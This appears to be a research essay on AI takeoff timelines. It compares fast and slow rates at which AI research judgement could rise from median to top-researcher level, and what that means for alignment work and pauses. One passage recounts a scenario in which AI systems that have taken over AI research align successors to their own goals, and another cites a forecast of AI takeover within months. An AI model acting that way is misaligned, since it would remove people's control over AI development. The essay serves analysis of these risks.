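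Part of this disagreement is about whether skill at AI research carries over to other work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is speeding up, but argues that METR's report covers only that kind of research, and that a system could become superhuman at it and still lack the data to become superhuman elsewhere. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

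Alignment research could fall on either side of this line, because improving a score on a given measure is much like ordinary AI research, but deciding what to measure is not.

### A short crossing and a long one

The tests by Jaffe and Sherburn give two very different rates of improvement for the same models. Measured by computing time, the best models' taste had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. But measured by final results, ignoring computing time, the models' scores relative to the experts had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

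A 3.7-fold gap is 1.9 doublings, which AI systems would cross in about six months at the faster rate and a little over two years at the slower one. The faster rate fits the AI Futures Model better, because that model defines taste as value per experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But an AI system can reach an expert's score much sooner without ever going far beyond it. If alignment needs a result that no expert has reached, the slower rate may be the better guide. All eight tasks had quick feedback, so possibly neither rate applies to conceptual research.

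ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, builds a similar difference into a version of the AI Futures Model by dividing research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold at a larger scale, which AI developers can test directly. The other is knowing whether a measured improvement reflects anything of real value. A lie detector that only picks up hesitant wording would fail in this second way, however well it performed at every scale.

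In ronbodkin's main scenario, each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves skill at judging scale by 3 standard deviations and skill at judging real value by only 0.5. Nobody has measured the lower figure, but the two rates are reasonable examples of fast and slow improvement. The table shows how long AI systems would take at each rate to rise 3.1 standard deviations, from the median researcher to the best in a thousand.

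| | Short crossing | Long crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement per year of progress at the 2025 pace | 3 standard deviations | 0.5 standard deviations |
| Progress needed, in years at the 2025 pace | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Time needed at twice that pace | 6 months | 3.1 years |
| Time needed at ten times that pace | 5 weeks | 7 months |

Suppose AI systems match the median researcher in September 2026, as in Lifland and colleagues' median case, and progress continues at twice the 2025 pace. They would then match the best researchers in March 2027 on the short estimate of the gap, or in October 2029 on the long one. If median-level systems are good enough for alignment research, developers could start handing work to them in September 2026. If not, developers would have to wait another six months on the short estimate or about three years on the long one.

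AI systems may also start below the median. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues gave open-ended questions seemed to be worse than the median researcher at interpreting their own results. If AI judgement about real value is one standard deviation below the median researcher's, it would need two more years of progress at the 2025 pace to reach the median. At twice that pace, it would reach the median in autumn 2027 and the top level in autumn 2030. Even if median-level systems are good enough, they would then still be a year away.

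Progress would probably accelerate, because better AI systems would speed up research. In ronbodkin's scenario, AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task arrives in February 2029. If both skills improved by 3 standard deviations a year, it would arrive in June 2027. The slower skill therefore delays the result by only 20 months, even though it improves at a sixth of the speed.

### AI development may speed up first

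Faster AI development shortens the crossing but doesn't make it safer. In the long crossing, AI systems advance by the equivalent of 6.2 years of progress, whether that takes six years or seven months. If AI development continued at its 2025 pace, the field's 600 or so full-time alignment researchers would do about 3,700 years of work between them during that crossing. If it went ten times as fast, they would have time for only about 370. Median-level systems would make up for the lost work only if they sped up alignment research as much as AI development, in this case tenfold.

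AI development will probably speed up more than alignment research, because its results are easier to score and companies earn money from them. Going by Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, median-level systems could make AI research about four times as fast. But if half of the time in alignment research goes on judgements that only the best people can make, alignment research would only double in speed, even if AI systems did everything else instantly. In one calendar year, AI would then advance by four years' worth of progress and alignment by at most two.

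Kokotajlo and Lifland reject strict limits of this kind. If an AI system chose experiments twice as well as people do, the company would need half as many, and every other step would also take less time. This objection is fair for top-level systems, but it gives little reason for hope about median-level ones, because their judgement is no better than that of the people they would help.

The usual reply is that the same AI systems can do both AI development and alignment research. A system that can improve a model's programming can also look for ways to improve its honesty, and a developer can move 10,000 copies from one project to the other much faster than it could retrain 10,000 people. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many of the skills of an extremely good AI researcher to carry over to other fields. If so, systems as good as the best researchers would become available for both kinds of work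 at about the same time, and alignment research would be delayed only as long as developers chose to use them for something else.

This reply is convincing for empirical alignment research, where agents have already found better training methods than the people in the comparison groups did. It is weaker for judgements that nobody can score. If a developer split the same systems' time equally between AI development and alignment, AI development would still become much faster, while progress on the hardest part of alignment would become only slightly faster.

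The systems would also need goals that lead them to help. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI systems that have taken over AI research solve the problem of aligning their successors, but align them to their own goals instead of people's. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works, although the company has too little time to be sure of that. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but found it very hard to make the international politics realistic.

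If AI systems improved quickly from the level of the median researcher to that of the best, a few months might be enough, provided developers spent them on alignment. If the improvement took much longer, a few months would not be enough even at twice the 2025 pace, and developers would have to choose between waiting for years and relying on systems whose judgement was still closer to the median.

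The best time to slow down also depends on which level alignment requires. If median-level systems are good enough, a developer should stop making AI more capable once it has such systems and can trust them. It could then use them for alignment research throughout the pause, without the problem getting harder. If alignment requires top-level ability, the best human researchers would have to supply the missing insight during a pause at that point. If they failed, the developer would eventually have to build a more capable system before knowing how to make it safe.

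Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or slow down well before they have a superhuman AI researcher, because they think no company is on course to align one. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano also called for a pause in November 2026 and thought that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. If progress runs at twice the 2025 pace, 600 people could do about 300 person-years of work during the short crossing from median-level to top-level systems. Each month of pause would add another 50 person-years, plus whatever the median-level systems could do in that month.
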